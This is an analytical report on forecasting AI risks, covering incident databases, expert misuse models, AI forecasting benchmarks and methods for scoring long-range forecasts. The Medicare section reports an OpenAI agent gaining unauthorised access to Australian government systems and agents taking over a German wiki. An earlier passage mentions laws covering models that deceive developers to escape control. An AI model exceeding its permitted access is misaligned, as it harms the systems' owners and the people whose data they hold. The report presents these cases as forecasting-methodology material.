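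Whether it would work on forecasts of harm is even less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth-wave probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, for smaller harmful events and for losses from cybercrime. Analysts will eventually be able to compare these estimates with the same people's accuracy on test scores and revenue. But raising everyone's risk estimates because they underestimated results on FrontierMath would assume that harm follows capability, which GDP, employment and public concern have so far not done.

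## Predicting AI incidents and misuse

Forecasting questions about AI incidents are more closely related to the harms that risk estimates describe than questions about test scores or revenue are. An incident might be a driverless car crash, a fraud that uses a faked video, or an AI agent breaking into a government website. Such events are common enough for forecasters to build a track record of predicting them, if someone keeps a reliable list of what happened.

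### The incident databases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. Its definition of an incident covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so what the database contains depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

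The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. An event counts as an incident if AI led to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or violated rights, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to an incident. In mid-2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, which inflates the count.

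The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents by cause and by type of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Forecasting how many AI frauds will occur next year requires categories like these, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but none has been applied to all its entries.

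Some governments also require companies to report incidents. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU definition mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Neither law requires authorities to publish the reports, so forecasters can't count on them to resolve public forecasting questions.

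The two public databases rely mainly on news, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They are likely to miss slow or scattered harms, such as a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = E × h × r,

where E is exposure (how much people use the AI systems), h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and r is the share of those events that reach the database. A rising count can therefore mean more use, more danger or more reporting.

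Small changes in reporting can have large effects on incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases pass each stage, the database records 1.6% of all cases. If 60% pass each stage, the count triples with no change in harm.

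Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the three factors for one type of harm, in which US users seek support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Their results depend greatly on what they count.

| What they count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harmful events described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over 5,000-fold |
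| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| Distinct individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Two entries that each summarise many cases account for nearly all of the jump in the second row. The last row extrapolates from OpenAI's published figures on its own users to users of all chatbots.

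Exposure, defined here as the number of conversations in which users seek this kind of support, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The estimated share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. If these estimates are right, total harm grew only because use tripled. Entries in the AI Incident Database grew 3.6 times as fast as harm, so most of their sixfold increase came from more reporting. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

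For driverless cars, news-based incident counts can be compared with a better record. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with monthly entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, so the entries explained less than 2% of the monthly variation in collisions. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. Even a perfect forecast of the database's counts would therefore have been almost no help in predicting the number of collisions.

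The number of incidents in the database was flat. Incidents per million miles driven appeared to fall, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the reports instead of counting them. The researchers identified from the reports alone when the company Cruise expanded in California and when it withdrew, and both events matched changes in the collision data. However, they had also analysed the collision data, so this was not a blind test.

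Few harms have a denominator for incident rates as good as miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, which is a weak indicator of how many fake videos people make. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

### Few predictions have outcomes

Few published predictions of AI incidents have known outcomes. The resolved AI questions from Metaculus, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are mostly about capabilities, companies and public opinion. The closest to incident predictions are AI Digest's three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, but a rating describes what a model might help people do, so it can rise without any harm occurring. The LEAP panel has forecast harmful events and cybercrime losses, but those forecasts have yet to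 resolve.

Abraham and colleagues use statistical models to forecast the number of deepfake incidents. The forecasts range from 2.6 to 16.4 a month over the following 12 months, or roughly 31 to 197 in total. The paper reports no outcomes, but a year of new database entries could show which model came closest. This would test only how well the models predict the number of incidents recorded in the database, which the experience with driverless cars suggests may be a poor guide to how many occur.

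### The Medicare breach and the closing date

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table follows the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account. The last date comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

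| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 24 September | The press reports the government's disclosure |

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether an AI agent would gain unauthorised access to an Australian government system by 31 July, and that this was the only such case. On 31 July the platform would have resolved the question as no, even though the event had already happened. A forecaster who had said 5% would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, and one who had said 60% would have received 0.36. With the correct answer, their scores would have been 0.90 and 0.16, giving the second forecaster the better (lower) score.

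Asking OpenAI on the closing date wouldn't have helped, because the company didn't discover the breach until August. In other cases, a company may know about an incident but not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

One solution is to ask what will happen by 31 July but resolve the question later. In the Medicare case, waiting 30 days would still have given the wrong answer, and the platform would have needed to wait at least 55. The right wait depends on the type of incident. For driverless cars, the average delay between an event and its report in the AI Incident Database was 170 days, though a few very late reports may account for much of that. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

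The platform could also ask whether a breach will become public by 31 July. That question can resolve on time, and the correct answer is no if no breach is public by then. But forecasters must predict disclosure as well as the breach. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of a breach, and a 40% chance that any breach would be public by the deadline, should answer 24%.

Late discovery nearly always changes answers from no to yes, so scoring questions too early favours low forecasts. Suppose 10 of 100 possible incidents happen, but only five are public when the questions close. A forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), ahead of one who always says 10% and gets 0.0500. Once the other five incidents become public, the scores change to 0.0925 and 0.0900, and the 10% forecaster is ahead. An archive that never corrects its answers would therefore tend to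 favour pooling rules that understate risk.

Questions about the number of breaches also depend on how incidents are counted. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four Australian government systems, which could count as one incident or four. Whether it counts as a harm is also debatable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records.

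In November 2026, Australia announced that it would require companies to report AI breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Mandatory reporting could raise the number of known breaches even if AI agents became safer, so forecasting the count for 2027 or 2028 partly means forecasting when the law will take effect.

### SaferAI's models of misuse

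Incident records are of little use for misuse that is rare, secret or still hypothetical. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, instead splits a scenario into parts and asks experts about each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, times the harm that results. For cybercrime this becomes:

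expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios. They first estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past data where they can. They then divide each attack into broad stages, all of which must succeed, so the probability of success is

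P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₂) × …,

where sᵢ means that stage i succeeds. Experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on a cybersecurity test. For every estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.

The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities they use Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, with 80% confidence that the true value lies between 15% and 50%. Beta(4, 8) fits these answers well, since it peaks at 30% and has 82% of its probability in that range, but its mean is 33%. The difference grows when several stages are multiplied together. Five best guesses of 30% multiply to 0.24%, while five means of 33% multiply to 0.41%. For quantities such as the number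 of attackers, the researchers use the related PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, b is the maximum and m is the peak.

A simulation then combines the experts' estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is an equal-weight linear pool of their distributions for the total risk.

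Pooling experts' overall probabilities can give a very different answer from pooling their estimates at each stage. If one expert gives each of five stages a 90% chance of success and another gives each 60%, their overall probabilities are 59% and 8%, which average 33%. Averaging at each stage first gives 75% for each stage, or 24% overall. SaferAI's approach accounts for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the others.

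Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached each made 50 estimates for one scenario, an attack on small businesses. They then discussed their estimates as a group and revised them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The researchers had no outcomes to check the estimates against, so they tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. A higher correlation shows that an expert took disagreement into account, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

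For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used only simulated experts, made by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional personas. They compared the simulated experts with the human experts on the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

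The gap can grow so large because the quantities are multiplied. If two of them are each 70% lower, the product falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the original, an elevenfold difference. Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that simulated experts can replace human ones. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves, perhaps only because all five are personas of one model and share many of its errors.

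Murray and colleagues warn against treating the results as forecasts. Data to test the results are scarce because attackers seldom describe their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. A coarse check may still be possible. If damage should have risen tenfold according to a model, but annual losses have hardly moved, something in the model is probably wrong. Controlled trials could also test individual factors.

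### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments.

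Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

In principle, this should greatly change the experts' risk estimates. Suppose an expert gave AI a 10% chance of matching the virologists in time to matter, and put the risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.17% if it did not. The overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% = 0.3%. Once AI has matched the virologists, the expert must move to 1.5% to be consistent, a fivefold increase. This increase follows from the expert's own answers, but readers of an archive that kept only the 0.3% could not calculate it.

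The median estimates also depended on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A year without an epidemic would do little to test any of these figures.

Forecasters made the opposite error when they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before a randomised trial of novices finished. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices with internet access alone, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Superforecasters came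 closest for the group with language models, forecasting 16%, while virologists forecast 40%.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists on the written test. So raising forecasts of practical help because AI had passed that test early would have made them less accurate. The groups also ranked differently than they had on the 2022 tournament's AI questions, where experts beat superforecasters. When Parry and colleagues told participants the trial's results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

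## Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems can forecast far more questions than people can, which makes them the quickest way to test rules for combining forecasts on events that have not happened yet. One round of ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasters, has 500 questions, slightly more than the Good Judgment Project resolved in four years. Some researchers also use AI systems in place of human experts to estimate risk, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks, so the systems' forecasting records are useful as evidence about those estimates too.

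### ForecastBench

Half of ForecastBench's questions, called market questions, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from armed conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia.

AI systems join at different times and answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those that happened to get easy ones. On market questions, the benchmark therefore subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public code and data, gives the published index as

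100 × (1 − √(A + C)),

where A is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over the whole question pool. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

The human comparison group consists of 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. On those questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. This gave them an index of 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but newer questions had proved harder for the markets, which raised C.

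In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

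Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is consistent with the earlier tournaments, where teams did better than individuals. The newest AI systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

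### FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of these, selected at random. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

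For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's probabilities and scores the bots against the professionals with

100 × ln(b/p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to what happened. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals said 66%, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

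| Season | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 6 points in either direction. Metaculus would need more than a thousand times as many questions to reliably detect a real gap of 0.26 points.

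The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professionals averaged 22.6 on a score that compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The six members of the bot team that made the top 20 on that score averaged about 18.0. This gap between individuals was more than three times the gap between the teams. One likely reason is that the professionals had read each other's comments, so their errors were less independent and taking the median cancelled fewer of them.

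The spring bots were ahead by 3.5 points on numerical questions and behind by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 27 numerical questions and 63 yes-or-no questions.

### Ten bots against 274

In summer 2026 Metaculus also combined the forecasts of all 274 bots. This larger team scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the team of the top ten. If both results have a similar standard error, the larger team's score is almost four standard errors below zero.

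A comparison like this is fair only if the top ten bots were chosen using other questions. Metaculus met this condition in the spring by ranking the bots by their total scores on 198 questions that the professionals did not answer, and using the other 99 for the test. It probably chose the summer ten in the same way, because it has used this procedure since early 2025.

If Metaculus had ranked the spring bots on all 297 questions, the team would have looked better than it was. Eight of the ten bots would have kept their places, but cassi and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot. Both replacements finished in the top 20 on the 99 test questions, and neither laertes nor nostreambot did.

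The spring analysis also covered other team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Performance declined as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. A team of four had the best score, but the differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best. Mannes and colleagues found a similar pattern for small selected crowds of people.

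A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but taking the median can't correct for a crowd in which most forecasters are weak. More than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own. These used different language models, but nearly all had the same short prompt, and none finished in the top ten. Including many such bots in a team adds a good deal of shared error.

This is one of the clearest successes for performance-based selection in any of the records, but the conditions were favourable. Metaculus had randomly split a single pool of questions into 198 for qualifying the bots and 99 for testing them, so the two sets were similar. Nobody has qualifying questions that resemble human extinction that closely.

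### Repeated runs and medians

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so developers often run a system several times and combine the results. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news before it forecasts. They compared several ways of combining ten runs on 498 ForecastBench questions.

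| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A language model weighs the ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A language model searches for facts that settle disagreements, then forecasts | 0.1125 |

The improvement from one run to the mean of ten implies that forecasts for the same question had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across runs. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135, because averaging can't remove errors common to every run.

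The mean and the median scored almost the same here, but they were further apart among members of the general public who answered the same questions, with the median scoring 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Among superforecasters, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. The choice between them seems to matter most when a crowd includes many careless forecasts.

Asking a language model to judge the ten forecasts worked less well than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The model beat the average only when it could look for new evidence, and even then the researchers kept its forecast only if it reported high confidence in the change. The benefit therefore came from extra information rather than better weighting.

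### Recalibration and caps

Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, probably because of how companies train them to answer users. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They took this factor from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to the benchmark.

They also fitted the correction to data. Fitting it to other ForecastBench questions gave a score of 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, so about half of the improvement disappeared.

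The same correction would have helped the superforecasters, whose best factor in hindsight was 1.72. The fitted value for the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster teams was 1.32. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because people who work alone share less of their evidence.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Many estimates of AI risk are much lower, and the ForecastBench results provide almost no evidence for or against extremising forecasts that low.

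Some bot makers cap their forecasts, for example by never going below 3% or above 97%. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of them prize winners. Among the winners, those who used caps tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. This is suggestive at best, because the survey covered many features of the bots. In the spring survey, Metaculus tested 33 features, and none was significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

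Caps might work under a log score because they lower the score slightly when an unlikely event doesn't happen and raise it a lot when it does. Suppose a cap raises a bot's forecast from 0.5% to 3%. On the FutureEval scale, this lowers the score by 2.5 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 179 if it does. The cap therefore improves the average score whenever events that the bot puts at 0.5% happen more than about 1.4% of the time, which is quite possible if the bot sometimes misreads a question. But an analyst who applied the same cap to estimates of AI risk would get 3% for every risk below that level, whatever the evidence.

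### Combining a model with market prices

Alur and colleagues also tested whether their system's forecasts could improve on market prices when combined with them. The system forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology at five dates each, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI system had 0.126. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

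They set the weights by leaving out one question at a time. The other four questions about the same market stayed in the training data, so this was not a fully independent test. However, with only one weight to fit, there was little room for overfitting. The result also agrees with Dana and colleagues' finding that people's stated probabilities improved on market prices.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, combining the AI system's forecasts with the market price worsened the score from 0.075 to 0.079. With so few questions, the data were consistent with any weight on the AI system from 42% to 100%. The system had probably already used the price, since its score of 0.075 matches the runs in which the prompt included the price. It scored 0.085 without it.

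### Backtests that contain the answer

These AIA Forecaster results come from backtests on events that had already happened. A model might have learned an outcome from its training data or might find it while searching. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless-looking search for "Google stock price analysis" could return an article that reports the answer, even if the search tool is told to exclude later articles, because web pages often carry the wrong date or change after publication.

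A few leaked answers can change a ranking. The full AIA system scored 0.1076 on the 498 questions, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. A system as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.1076 if it knew the answers to 3% of the questions.

The researchers used a language model to look for leaks and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained one. Removing every flagged response changed the score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing its forecasts with 50% on the questions with the most flags gave 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but the language model missed nine of the 25 leaks in a sample of 502 searches that they also checked by hand.

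A live test is more convincing than a backtest because outcomes that don't exist yet can't leak. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show which was more accurate, but the result gives no sign that the backtest greatly exaggerated the system's skill. Without search, the same system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

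Leaked outcomes can also bias a comparison between pooling rules. Suppose nine runs put an event at 30%, while a tenth has access to the outcome and puts it at 99%. The mean is 37% and the median is 30%. If the event happened, the mean scores better, but only because it gives some weight to the leak. Performance weighting is even more vulnerable to this bias, since it would give the most weight to the system with the most access to leaked outcomes. Analysts should therefore choose between rules using questions whose outcomes are not yet known, where they can.

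### Copying the market price

ForecastBench uses live questions, but its prompts for market questions include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions to see how much the forecasters had added beyond the market price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Repeating the older price would score 70.9 on the published index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher.

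The two most discussed entries did better, with Cassi's system scoring 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Both beat even the newer price in separate tests without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these tests are fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. The superforecasters had seen the older price too, and some mentioned it in their reasons.

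The Institute also ran its own simple baseline models on the same questions, with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score of 50 for always answering 50%. The models would have scored higher by repeating the price unchanged.

A forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. But heavy reliance on prices makes a track record much less useful for testing pooling rules. If 50 systems all start from the same price and add small random changes, any average of their forecasts will be close to that price, and extremising will treat one piece of evidence as if it were many. No liquid market prices the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2100, so an analyst would want to know how well the systems forecast without a price. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 on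 ForecastBench's market questions, against 0.096 for the price alone, which suggests that a system with good search can forecast well without a price, at least on short-run questions and in a backtest.

### Simulated experts for AI risk

AI systems have practical advantages as a source of risk estimates. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An AI system could estimate every step of hundreds of risk scenarios and redo the estimates whenever new evidence appeared, which no panel of busy specialists would do. It could also build a long track record on questions that resolve.

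Researchers have judged simulated experts by how closely their answers match those of real specialists, as SaferAI did, but matching people does not guarantee accuracy. A perfect simulation of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would have repeated their mistake of giving AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Simulated experts could also closely match a survey because the language model memorized its results. Language models are trained on large amounts of published text, which may include the surveys that researchers want them to reproduce. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing simulated experts with unpublished surveys.

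The good results on ForecastBench and FutureEval are also poor evidence that simulated experts forecast well, because they come mostly from systems that search widely and combine many forecasts. A language model with only a persona and a prompt may be closer to the baseline models that scored 51.5.

If the errors of five personas of one model have a correlation of 0.9, the five are worth only about 1.1 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies should help, but these models are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, which could give them the same biases. For example, if their forecasts are all pulled towards 50%, they will all overestimate rare risks, and their agreement will make the estimates look more reliable than they are.

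A further problem with AI systems' forecasts about AI is that the companies that train the models have a stake in how dangerous AI appears. Training a model to be reassuring or cautious could shift its risk estimates even if nobody intended this. FutureEval includes questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. An analyst could use these to test whether each company's models are more biased on questions about that company than on questions about its rivals. Even if the test found no such bias, the models could still be biased about catastrophes.

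Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how its skill declines on other kinds. His first example is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on conditional forecasts. These are slow to test, even for a system that makes thousands of them, because each can be scored against an outcome only if its condition comes true.

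## Scoring judgments whose outcomes will not be known in time

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in time for the scores to be useful. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of that risk. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reward and check such forecasts. Some methods encourage effort or measure agreement. Others test whether a person's answers are consistent, or whether they are right about a smaller question that does resolve.

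### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser puts skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, asks both the same question, and pays people more the closer they come to predicting the other team's median answer. Scores are ready within days, even for a question about 2100.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) explains why this should make people put in effort. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They could all win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they have to do it too in order to win.

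Honesty depends on what forecasters expect of the other team. Suppose a forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth θ and π(f − m)² for missing the other team's answer m, where f is the forecast, α is how much the person cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is

f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[m])/(α + π),

where E means the forecaster's expectation. Someone who expects the other team to be unbiased has the same expectation for m as for θ, and so reports an honest belief. But someone who believes a risk is 10%, and expects the other team to say 1%, does best to report 2.8% if π is four times α. In that case the method rewards conformity.

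Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a team with a strong track record. Private information should also matter less in a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. These replies are less convincing for AI risk, because forecasters already know that superforecasters tend to give low estimates and AI experts higher ones. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues themselves say it is critical that neither team can know the other's prior views.

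In June 2021 the researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon resolve. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 deaths in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its prizes awarded by random draw. Seventeen superforecasters also answered, competing on accuracy.

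| Basis for the prizes | People | Error of median forecasts | Error across five percentiles | Typical time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are scaled so that the random-draw group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower is better. Predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting the outcomes when the researchers scored only people's median forecasts (p = 0.40), and slightly worse when they scored all five percentiles (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the random-draw group.

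This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but weaker evidence that it would produce accurate forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters were competing to predict outcomes less than four weeks away, so anyone trying to match them was predicting forecasts that would be scored against what happened. On a question about 2100, each team would be predicting the forecasts of another team that would not be scored against outcomes either.

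Karger and colleagues had already used the method in August 2020 on questions that nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Asking about immediate adoption avoids a common confusion between a policy's effects and the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. Otherwise, a forecaster might expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate simply because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

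The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported some of these rankings, such as the low ranking for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But they found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy.

The teams agreed with one another but shared a large error. Assuming no new policies, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. An analyst who had treated the teams' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been too confident in both forecasts.

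Some forecasters may also have answered strategically. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

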